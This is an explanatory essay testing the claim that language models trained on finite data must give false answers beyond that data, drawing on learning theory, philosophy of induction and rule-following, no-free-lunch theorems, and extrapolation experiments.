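# Whether learned models must lose track of truth beyond their training data

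## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, called a "token". Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until its predictions match a very large but finite body of text, rather than writing facts into it. People then ask the model questions that this text may not settle, and some of its answers are fluent but false. Such output is usually called hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements. Newer models hallucinate less than older ones, but some people think no model could stop entirely, because a system that learns from finite data, without any outside indication of what is true, must give false answers to some questions.

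Armendariz (2025), in *Ungrounded Divergence*, puts this case directly. Matthew Armendariz is a business lawyer in Texas with a philosophy degree, and he writes for other lawyers who have to decide whether to trust a machine's citations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns from finite data. No body of text covers every possible input, so the learned function has to go beyond the cases its developers fitted it to.
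2. The model has no access to truth as a constraint. Training rewards predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence agrees with the facts, and the model has no way of checking its output against the world.
3. The model draws its output at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers.
4. Therefore any system with these three features will give answers that diverge from truth on novel inputs, whatever its size and however its developers tune it afterwards.

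Armendariz writes that the conclusion "is not a prediction about current models that future models might escape" but a consequence of the architecture. He borrows the reasoning from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that any finite set of examples fits many different rules. He uses "truth" in the ordinary sense, as when a lawyer asks whether a cited case exists. A more general term is ground truth, the correct answer regardless of what the model or its training text contains. A model tracks truth over some range of inputs if its answers there are right because they vary with the facts. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about capitals would be right about France without tracking the truth.

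The premises need clarifying before anyone can test them. The second contains two claims, one about the aim of training and one about what information the model can use when it answers. The third probably matters least to the argument, since a program that always took the most probable token could also be wrong. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, and on what it means for an input to lie beyond the training data.

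### How developers fit a model to examples

Fitting starts from a loss function, a rule that turns the gap between a predicted answer and the correct one into a number, with zero for a perfect match. In the standard vocabulary, which Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, sets out, inputs x and answers y come in pairs from some probability distribution. The risk of a model f is its average loss over that whole distribution. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has the whole distribution. Developers have n examples from it, so they minimise the average loss on those instead:

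$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A computer carries out empirical risk minimisation in many small steps, each adjusting the model's parameters in a direction that lowers the average loss on the training data.

For a language model in its first and longest stage of training, x is a stretch of text and y is the token that came next. The loss is small when the model gave that token a high probability. The "correct answer" is therefore whichever token the text contains, even if the text is wrong. If many people have written down the same mistake, the model can lower its loss by repeating it. OpenAI also points out that statements in this stage have no true/false labels, and that the training set contains only examples of fluent language. Armendariz's second premise describes this stage accurately. It is less clear how well the premise describes later stages, in which developers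 reward some answers over others.

The training distribution is the distribution that the examples come from, and its support is the set of inputs to which it gives some probability. (For a continuous quantity, an input belongs to the support if every small neighbourhood around it has some probability.) Suppose someone fits a model of house prices to sales of houses between 50 and 200 square metres, with every size in between possible. A house of 131 square metres is in the support even if none of the examples is that size, but a house of 400 square metres is outside it. Premise 1 is strictly about the finite sample, not the support.

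The support is easy to state for houses but not for text. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, note that the support is often unknown and hard to estimate, particularly when inputs have many dimensions. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) faces the same problem with language models, whose training text is so vast that it is hard to name an input that is surely foreign to it. Its workaround was to train a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then feed it stories with typos in a chosen share of the words. This made it possible to know what lay outside the training data, but the model was much simpler than the ones people use.

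### Three ways of being beyond the data

Arjovsky gives the example of a translation program that is trained on United Nations documents and then given one it hasn't seen. The new document comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Classical learning theory covers this situation and can guarantee a low error rate given enough examples. Its bounds assume that, as *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) puts it, the student faces only "types of problems that were covered in class."

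Now let ordinary users send in their own sentences. They use colloquial turns more often and diplomatic ones less. If the UN documents contained all these kinds of sentence, only in other proportions, the inputs are out of distribution (drawn from a different distribution than the training data) but still inside the support. Here something can still be proved. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, reproduce a standard result: if no set of inputs is more than κ times as probable in use as in training, then

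$$R_{\text{test}}(f) \le \kappa \, R_{\text{train}}(f)$$

where both R's are risks, averages over the full distributions. The reason is simple. Each input contributes its loss times its probability, and no probability has grown by more than a factor of κ.

The guarantee can be weak. Arjovsky describes a network that learns to recognise cows from photographs in which 90 per cent of the cows stand on grass. The network uses the green background as its cue, so it misses the other 10 per cent. If it is shown only cows on beaches, κ is 10 and the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent, which this network would reach even though every photograph is still within the support. Arjovsky observes that enough examples would in principle fix the problem, since the animal's shape predicts the label perfectly and the background does not.

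The last possibility is an input outside the support, such as the 400-square-metre house. Pfister and Bühlmann, like *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025), use "extrapolation" to mean prediction for such inputs. The bound above gives no guarantee here, because an input with zero probability in training would need an infinite κ. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also points out that the training distribution determines the right answer only on the region it covers. Changing the price of every house above 200 square metres would leave the training distribution exactly the same, so no number of further samples from it could reveal the change.

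An input can be novel in this sense and still look ordinary. Netanyahu and colleagues single out inputs whose parts all appear in the training data but never together. A question that combines a familiar legal doctrine with a familiar jurisdiction for the first time would be an example, and such combinations are common in language.

Armendariz does not distinguish these situations. Premise 1 is about going beyond observed cases, which covers all of them, including the new UN document, where theory predicts success. Elsewhere he means inputs "sufficiently different" from the training distribution. His definition of ungrounded divergence refers to inputs outside the domain where the learned function "has any grounding". If that domain is wherever the model is right, the claim is true by definition and gives no information about data. If "domain" means the support, the claim could turn out to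 be false.

### The convex-hull definition, and why it misleads

A rival, geometrical definition of extrapolation has caused a good deal of confusion. Each training example is a point in space, with one coordinate per measurement (for an image, one per pixel). The convex hull of these points is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around them. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. For house sizes, the hull is the range from the smallest house to the largest, and the definition matches ordinary usage.

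It stops matching once there are many coordinates. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is below. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion examples. For a small image of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels, it is around $10^{115}$. (The theorem concerns the limit, so these are rough magnitudes.)

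Balestriero and colleagues also checked real image collections, because photographs are not spread evenly through a ball. One test used a million training photographs and 100,000 test photographs from ImageNet, each described by 512 numbers from the internal activity of a trained network. When they kept 10 of those numbers, about 90 per cent of the test photographs lay inside the training hull, but when they kept 30, only about 1 per cent did. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) had already reported that all test images in standard collections fall outside the hull.

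*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses a circle to show why this happens. If any number of points on a circle are joined to form a polygon, a new point on the circle will lie outside the polygon unless it coincides with an earlier one, even though it comes from the same distribution. In high dimensions, most of a solid body's volume is near its surface, so most data behave like points on the circle.

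Networks classify most of those test photographs correctly even though almost all of them lie outside the hull, so being outside the hull is a poor guide to error. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and call for a better geometrical definition. Predictions can also be unreliable inside the hull. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes networks trained only on inputs of 0 and 1. All of them predict well at those two values, but their predictions differ from one another at values in between, which are inside the hull but outside the support.

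Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the result depends on the choice of coordinates. On the circle, every new point lies between two old ones if position is measured by angle. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last layer of several small image classifiers from 128 numbers to 8 or even 4, lost almost no accuracy, and found nearly all test images inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half were inside, so hull membership could be compared with distance to the nearest training example as a predictor of mistakes. Distance predicted mistakes well, but hull membership was unreliable. The networks tended to misclassify images deep inside the hull but far from any training example, and to correctly classify images just outside it but close to one. These were simple networks tested on two small image collections,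 so the findings may not carry over to language models.

The claim that "everything is extrapolation" supports neither side. It can't show that models must fail beyond their training data, because by this standard they go beyond it constantly and mostly succeed. It also can't show that they extrapolate well in the sense that matters here, because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

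### Four readings of "must"

Even if we define "beyond the data", the claim that a model must lose track of truth there can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is an existence claim: every model is wrong on at least some inputs. A single wrong answer in a trillion would make it true. OpenAI's example is a program that has to state a pet's birthday from a photograph. Nothing in the photograph reveals the date, so a program that always names one will make mistakes, however advanced it is. This depends on the program always naming a date, because one that replies "I don't know" (called abstention) gives no false answer.

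A second reading, the no-guarantee claim, is that the training data alone don't ensure that a model is right beyond them. Pfister and Bühlmann mention a drug trial on adults whose results someone wants to apply to infants. The trial data alone can't settle what the drug does to infants, though its effect may well be the same. This reading is correct for inputs outside the support, where extrapolation is, in their words, "impossible without additional extrapolation assumptions." With an assumption it becomes possible, at least roughly. For example, the data might show a curve that passes through 5 at the edge of the observed range and has a slope between −1 and 2 everywhere inside it. If we also assume that the slope stays within those limits outside the range, which the data alone can't establish, the curve must lie between 3 and 9 two units further on.

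Most users care about frequency, that is, whether models are wrong on a large share of inputs beyond their data. Here the three premises are little help. OpenAI gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Armendariz's three features are meant to hold for every language model, including these two. Yet the two models' shares of false answers differ almost threefold, so those features alone don't determine the rate.

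The fourth reading is a no-signal claim, that a model has no internal sign that it has left the region where it is reliable. Armendariz holds that producing a false answer is, from within, indistinguishable from producing a true one. The same computation would then produce both invented and genuine case citations, with nothing to mark the invented ones. The SimpleQA figures give some reason to doubt this. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24 per cent right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46 per cent. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had withheld answers at random, its accuracy across all questions would be expected to be about half that of o4-mini, but it was only slightly lower. This is only weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways and the comparison does not show which questions lay outside their training data.

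Armendariz shifts between all four claims. Premise 1 supports the no-guarantee claim. The conclusion, that such systems "will produce divergent outputs on novel inputs", could be about existence or frequency, while his warning that errors are especially common in law is clearly about frequency. The definition of ungrounded divergence introduces the no-signal claim, which he later softens by granting that low confidence in the next token offers "a partial signal" of trouble.

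OpenAI also gives him less support than he needs. He quotes the company's statement that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions are unanswerable. In the next entry of the same list, OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. He writes that future remedies "may reduce frequency" without escaping the structure. That is consistent with the existence and no-guarantee claims, but a lawyer deciding how far to trust a citation would want to know whether errors occur three times in four or once in a million.

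## Why finite data fit many different rules

Nobody disputes Armendariz's first premise, that a model trained on finite data has to generalize beyond that data. People disagree about what follows from it, and they did so long before language models existed, because humans also learn from finite experience.

### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

David Hume raised the problem in 1739. Bread that looks a certain way has always nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning supports this expectation. The reasoning seems to need the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and he argued that nobody can support that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument as a dilemma. Pure logic can't establish the assumption, because there is no contradiction in the next loaf being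 poisonous. Experience can't establish it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it.

Hume asked only what justifies such predictions, and did not conclude that they are false. He attributed them to habit, which he regarded as a natural instinct, and he thought this instinct might serve people better than slow and fallible reasoning.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a problem remains even if we grant Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If the future resembles the past, the first emerald examined after t should be green, but it should also be grue, which for that emerald means blue. So the assumption gives no prediction until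 someone specifies in what respect the future will resemble the past.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition includes a date. Let "bleen" be "grue" with the colours swapped. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so to them our word would be the one with a date in its definition. There is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary. Goodman's own answer was that people trust "green" because they have made many predictions with it in the past and hardly any with "grue". Like Hume's appeal to habit, this describes how people make predictions but doesn't show that those predictions must succeed.

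Kripke's version, which Armendariz borrows, comes from a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. She now meets the sum 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, write as

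$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All her earlier sums fit both functions. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past usage is 5.

Kripke's question differs from Hume's and Goodman's, although his example resembles grue. Hume and Goodman ask what justifies a prediction about the next loaf or the next emerald, while Kripke asks what fact makes it true that she was following one rule and not the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't identify anything that singles out plus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. She might cite a general instruction she learned at school, but the sceptic can give its words a quus-like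 reading too. The philosopher David Lewis replied that plus is the more natural function, since quus does different things in different cases. Critics doubt that "natural" has a clear sense that covers mathematical functions.

The difference matters because Armendariz's claim that a model's answers will diverge from the truth assumes that there is a truth. If the sceptic is right, there is no fact about what "plus" means, and 5 is no more a mistake than 125. (Kripke called the idea that nothing means anything "insane and intolerable".) So Armendariz can't accept all of Kripke's argument. He uses only the point that finite examples fit many rules, which Goodman had already made.

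### Kripke's argument applied to language models

Barman and colleagues develop this comparison further. A language model learns what a word contributes from the contexts in which it occurs, so its training text corresponds to the woman's earlier sums. No finite set of contexts determines how to use the word in new ones. They apply the same reasoning to testing, since a model that passes a test, even one with inputs unlike its training data, has only agreed with the intended rule on finitely many more cases. This seems right, because a perfect score on sums of up to forty digits fits both plus and a version of quus that departs from plus only at fifty digits.

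Barman and colleagues consider several replies. One is that a trained model is more than a record of past examples because it has dispositions. Its parameters fix a probability for every possible next token after any text it can take in, including texts that nobody has written. They respond by asking how we know that this is a disposition to add and not to "quadd", and what justifies the assumption that new inputs will follow the same distribution as the training data.

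The first of these questions is easier to answer for a program than for a person, since anyone can run the program on 68 + 57 and see the answer, though nobody can run it on every sum. Dispositions don't provide a standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions settled what she meant, 28 would be correct. But when people ask whether a model adds correctly, arithmetic provides the standard, so the model's dispositions don't have to. The question about new inputs is harder, but it is Hume's question, not Kripke's, and Barman and colleagues themselves insist that the two problems are distinct.

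Another reply is that developers can build in an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit its data equally well. Barman and colleagues grant that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure. They object that this gives it no general ability to follow rules and doesn't show that it can learn new ones. Even if they are right, a model only needs a bias that suits addition to answer addition problems correctly beyond its data. They concede that a bias they added was "doing most of the work" in their own tests on long sums.

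In "learning in the limit", a learner sees more and more examples, may revise its guess, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right rule for good. For example, a learner might have to judge whether every number in an endless list is positive. It can accept the claim until it sees a counterexample, so it reaches the right answer after at most one change of mind. Barman and colleagues answer that this assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.

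That is a fair reply to the sceptic, but it doesn't help anyone worried about a model's accuracy, because no finite amount of data can show that the learner has made its last change. After a million positive numbers the next may still be negative, so success in the limit doesn't guarantee that the learner is right at any finite stage. Barman and colleagues also cite a theorem that some learners can't succeed even in the limit with a single change of mind. It applies to learners that give roughly equal probability to different continuations beyond their data. A learner with a strong bias doesn't do that, so the theorem doesn't affect the previous reply.

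The last reply is Kripke's own, that 125 is correct because a community of speakers would accept it and would correct anyone who said 5. Barman and colleagues think this reply works better for people than for models. A speaker lives among others who keep correcting her, while a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They add that the community's practice determines which answer counts as correct but doesn't explain what ability produces it. Both points are reasonable, but the first is about how people test models. It wouldn't apply to a model whose users report its mistakes and whose developers train it on those reports.

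So their answers establish that the training data alone don't justify one continuation over another. But they go too far when they infer that we should not expect models to have learned rules from finite use. Only the experiments they report can support this prediction about what models will do. The philosophical argument can't, because it would equally imply that children don't learn to add.

### No-free-lunch theorems, worked on three bits

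In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert gave the problem a mathematical form in what researchers call the no-free-lunch theorems. A tiny case shows how they work. Suppose that every input is a string of three bits and the correct answer is always 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the answers for six inputs:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
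|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |

Most people would guess that the answer copies the last bit, which gives 0 for 110 and 1 for 111. But the six examples say nothing about the other two inputs, and four of the 256 rules fit them perfectly:

| Rule when the first two bits are both 1 (otherwise copy the last bit) | 110 | 111 | Accuracy of the guess on these two |
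|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last bit here too | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Reverse the last bit | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The average accuracy is one half. Someone who guessed "reverse the last bit" would get the same four scores in a different order, and so would someone who tossed a coin once for each unseen input and kept the results. The last three rules resemble quus because they match the obvious rule on every example but differ from it on unseen inputs.

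A textbook section called *Limitations* states that, for any training set and any two predictors A and B, A does better than B on the unseen inputs under exactly as many of the rules that fit the training data as B does better than A. This holds even if B is the worst of all predictors on the training data. In larger examples, even more rules fit. With 20-bit inputs and a thousand different training examples, the number of rules left is 2 to the power of about a million.

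The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these theorems as a version of the first half of Hume's dilemma. For any learning method, there are possible worlds in which it does badly, so logic alone can't show that it will do well. The figure of one half depends on the further assumption that all the rules are equally likely. In such a world, the answer for one input would have no connection with the answer for any other, and few people think we live in a world like that. *Limitations* concludes that learning is possible because some rules are more likely than others, but that a learner needs a bias as well as data.

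The usual bias is to pick the simplest rule that fits, but what counts as simple depends on how the inputs are written down. *Limitations* gives an example with the same three bits, called x, y and z. The rule "answer 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1" is awkward to state in terms of x, y and z. But the same information can be written as three other bits: a is 1 if an odd number of x, y and z are 1, b is 1 if x and y differ, and c is 1 if y and z differ. The awkward rule then becomes "copy a", while "copy the last bit" becomes the longer rule "answer 1 if a and b differ". This is Goodman's point about "green" and "grue", and it matters to engineers because they have to choose some representation for the inputs.

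### Two processes that nearly agree inside a window

The no-free-lunch theorems count every conceivable rule, including absurd ones. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem can arise with only two candidate rules, both of which can be sensible.

Suppose that one of two known processes, P₁ or P₂, generates some data. All the inputs come from a limited range, the window. Inside it the two processes almost agree: the root-mean-square difference between their outputs is at most ε. Outside it they may differ as much as you like. Each of the n measurements carries random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A test is any procedure that looks at the n measurements and names one of the processes. Aguilar and colleagues' Proposition 1 bounds how often it can be right:

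$$\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \Pr(\text{test names } P_k \mid P_k \text{ is true}) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, so Φ(0) is one half. The left-hand side is the test's success rate in its worse case. Without the minimum the bound would be false, since a test that always returns P₁ is right whenever P₁ is true.

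The worse of two success rates can't be higher than their average, so bounding the average is enough to prove the result. Once the inputs are fixed, the measurements are one of two points plus noise. The distance S between these points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between P₁ and P₂ at each input. The best possible test picks whichever process makes the data more probable, and a standard calculation shows that it is right with probability Φ(S/2σ). On average S² is at most nε². Because Φ(√v/2σ) rises more and more slowly as v grows, averaging over different draws of the inputs can't raise the success rate above the value at v = nε², which is the bound.

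For ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, so that the noise is a hundred times larger than the gap, the numbers come out as follows:

| Measurements n | √n·ε/(2σ) | Highest possible worst-case success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.00 | above 0.999 |

With a thousand measurements, then, no method is guaranteed to do much better than a coin toss, because every method has only those measurements to work with. This applies to choosing the process with the lower training loss and to cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly holds back part of the data and checks which candidate predicts it better.

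The table also shows the result's limits. If the processes differ at all inside the window, enough measurements will distinguish them, and a million is not many by the standards of machine learning. The bound is permanent only when ε is zero, in which case it equals one half for every n. Aguilar and colleagues give a simple example in which one process is zero everywhere and the other is zero up to the edge of the window, then rises in a straight line. The house prices in the previous section are another example.

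Aguilar and colleagues point out that their result and the no-free-lunch theorems call for opposite remedies. Assuming that the true rule is smooth or simple gets around the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't help choose between two candidate rules that are both smooth and simple. Measurements from just beyond the window do help with that choice, because the candidates start to differ there. Such measurements are no use in the no-free-lunch setting, where the answer at one point gives no information about the answer at any other.

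### The sine experiment

Their main illustration uses the sine function and a polynomial that imitates it, the ninth-degree Taylor polynomial:

$$x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^5}{120} - \frac{x^7}{5040} + \frac{x^9}{362880}$$

Between −π and π, sine and the polynomial are nearly the same, with a root-mean-square difference of 0.0016. Even at x = π, where sine is 0, the polynomial is only about 0.007. They diverge outside this range, and at x = 3π, where sine is again 0, the polynomial is about 796.

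Aguilar and colleagues trained a small neural network on values of sine between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. They then trained an identical network on the same values but replaced the input x with the pair (sin x, cos x). The errors below are averages, given as a percentage of the average size of the correct answer.

| What the network received | Error inside the window | Error outside, if sine is the truth | Error outside, if the polynomial is the truth |
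|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

The two networks perform equally well inside the window. Outside it, the second is nearly perfect, while the first does worse than a program that always answers 0, which would have an error of 100 per cent. The second network succeeds because sine and cosine repeat. Each x between π and 3π has the same sine and cosine as some x inside the window, so the test contains nothing new for that network.

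The comparison favors the second network because one of its two inputs is the right answer, so it only has to learn to copy that input. The last column shows the drawback of relying on it. If the polynomial had been the true process, the same predictions would have been almost entirely wrong, and this would barely have shown in the training error.

Pretrained models from other teams behaved similarly. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, had an error of 226.2 per cent outside the window when given x and 0.1 per cent when given the sine and cosine, with no change to its parameters. TimesFM, a forecasting model, had a much lower error from the raw series, 8.9 per cent. However, it continued the curve as a sine wave even when its data came from the polynomial, so its built-in bias suited only one of the two processes.

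Proposition 1 doesn't explain this failure, because the experiment has no noise. As σ shrinks towards zero the bound rises to 1, so it rules nothing out, as Aguilar and colleagues say. Anyone who knew that the answer was either sine or the polynomial could tell which from one exact measurement near π, so the data contained enough information to separate the two. The network that received x fitted the window with a different curve, which levels off outside it. When the researchers trained it on the polynomial instead, its error outside the window was 154.3 per cent measured against sine and 100.5 per cent against the polynomial, so it had found neither. The network failed because it tends towards some of the countless curves that fit about equally well over others.

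A related experiment, in which the true function was again a sine, used cross-validation to choose between four ways of representing x. It picked the sine-and-cosine version in 244 of 300 runs and a polynomial in the other 56. When the candidates were scored instead on a thin strip of data just outside the training window, the correct version was chosen in all 300 runs. Cross-validation's success rate of about four in five was far better than chance, so data from inside the window carried some information about what lay beyond it, but not enough to rely on.

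### From a missing guarantee to actual errors

These arguments prove the no-guarantee claim, that training data alone cannot ensure that a model is right beyond them. Either Goodman's emerald example or Proposition 1 with ε = 0 is enough to show this.

They prove that for every model there is some possible world, consistent with its training data, in which it makes mistakes. They don't prove that any model makes mistakes in the actual world, and Armendariz needs every model to do so. In the three-bit example, "copy the last bit" makes at least one mistake under three of the four remaining rules and none under the fourth. If the fourth rule is the true one, the learner has gone beyond its data and got everything right, although the data didn't guarantee it. So even the existence claim doesn't follow from the first premise.

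The average accuracy of one half is taken over all the rules that might have been true, most of which aren't, so it doesn't support the claim about how often models err. A lawyer, for example, can't use it to estimate how often a model will invent a case.

The arguments apply to people as much as to machines. Hume was writing about people who eat bread, and Kripke's sceptic was questioning a human being. Each of us has done only finitely many additions, so there are numbers larger than any we have added. Proposition 1 covers any way of choosing between the two processes from the same measurements, including a statistician's judgement. Yet someone who learned to add from a few hundred worked examples will usually get 68 + 57 right. If language models go wrong more often than people do, finite data alone can't explain the difference.

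## How a learner's built-in assumptions decide what it predicts beyond the data

People who practise sums tend to learn addition and not quus, a function that matches addition on the sums they practised but differs on others. Learning programs also have such tendencies, called inductive biases. The main theoretical reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that a program only has to be right in our world, and its success there depends on whether its inductive bias suits the facts.

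### Guarantees relative to a list of candidate rules

Wolpert concluded from his theorems that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By that reasoning, a developer who picks the candidate that scores worst on held-out data is as justified as one who picks the best. Yet textbooks contain proofs that picking the best works. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) try to explain how both can be true.

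Sterkenburg and Grünwald object partly to the average, which treats all rules as equally likely. Nobody could learn anything in a world like that, so all methods tie there. Wolpert replied that anyone who thinks our world is different has to prove it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because his conclusion needs the equal weighting and he gives no good reason for it. Without the weighting, there is still a weaker result that every learner does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

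The rest of their answer is that the theorems treat a learner as something that takes in data and returns a rule. Many standard methods take in two things, the data and a list of candidate rules. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If there are N candidates, and the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, then on average

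$$\text{risk of the chosen rule} - \text{risk of the best candidate} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}$$

Suppose a method picks, from a million candidate rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 10,000 examples. That rule's expected error rate is at most 2.6 percentage points above the best candidate's. A trillion candidates would raise this limit only to 3.7 points. A method that picks the rule with the most mistakes has an expected error rate within the same margins of the worst candidate's. So the two methods are not equivalent when the list of candidates is fixed.

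This is a good defence of the methods, but it leaves open where the list comes from. If every candidate on the list is bad, the best one is bad too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any argument for a particular list will rest on earlier inductions, which leads back to Hume's problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that the justification is always relative to the chosen list.

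A more serious gap for extrapolation is that the proof requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this condition can be loosened a little "but not much beyond", so the guarantee doesn't apply to the 400-square-metre house. They also note that deep learning is a harder case because the method is difficult to separate from the list. A large network could represent an enormous variety of rules, and its design and training method determine which ones it tends to learn.

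### Solomonoff's bound on total error

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that uses every computable rule for guessing the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each rule is a program that assigns probabilities to the next bit. Its only bias is towards short programs, because a program that is ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. The predictor then multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to the bits so far, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' probabilities for the next bit.

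Suppose that the sequence comes from a computable source, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities, and that the shortest such program is K bits long. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the earlier bits, and let Mₜ be the predictor's probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

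The proof starts from the true program's weight in the average, which is at least 2^−K. The predictor therefore gives any sequence at least 2^−K times the probability that the source gives it, which means its natural log probability for the sequence is at most K ln 2 below the source's. This gap is the sum of the gaps on the individual bits, and by a standard inequality the expected gap on each bit is at least twice the expected squared error. So the expected squared errors add up to at most half of K ln 2.

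For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total over an infinite sequence is at most 347. If the source involves no chance, each wrong guess uses up at least one of the K bits, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. These limits hold even though the predictor starts out knowing only that the source is computable.

No program can carry out Solomonoff's calculation, because that requires determining which programs eventually produce an output, which no program can do in general. Computable substitutes can't have the same guarantee, as shown by a 1963 argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite. For any prediction program, we can build a sequence by running the program and writing down the opposite of its prediction at each step. The program gets every bit of this sequence wrong, even though another program could predict the sequence perfectly.

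The bound also covers only the sequence the predictor observes, and the predictor sees the right answer after every guess. Suppose the sequence encodes sums of numbers below 57. The predictor will soon get these right, but the bound doesn't cover its answer to 68 + 57, which never comes up. If the question did come up and the true rule was quus, the predictor would probably favour 125, because addition has the shorter program, and would correct itself only after seeing the right answer.

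The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs. A sequence with 0s up to the trillionth place and 1s after that has a short program, so the predictor will make few mistakes on it, but one will almost certainly be a confident mistake after a trillion correct guesses. The predictor can recover from that mistake because it sees the correct digit afterward, but a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can't recover unless someone supplies the right answer in its input.

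Goodman's problem also arises here, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching to another language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. The switch doesn't affect whether the total error is finite, but it can change any particular prediction.

### What trained networks predict far from their data

Nobody writes down a neural network's bias, so researchers have to work it out. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied one of the simplest designs, a feedforward network of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, every unit eventually either stays positive or stays at 0. The network's output then follows a straight line, because it is a sum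 of straight lines.

Researchers already knew that these networks' predictions eventually follow a straight line as inputs move away from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved how quickly this happens. The slope of the output approaches a constant, and at distance t from the origin the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers two-layer networks with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

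Such a network can be right far from its data only if the true function is also close to a straight line in each direction. Xu and colleagues' networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Neither the sine function in the previous section nor its polynomial imitation is close to straight there, so a ReLU network given only x would probably miss both.

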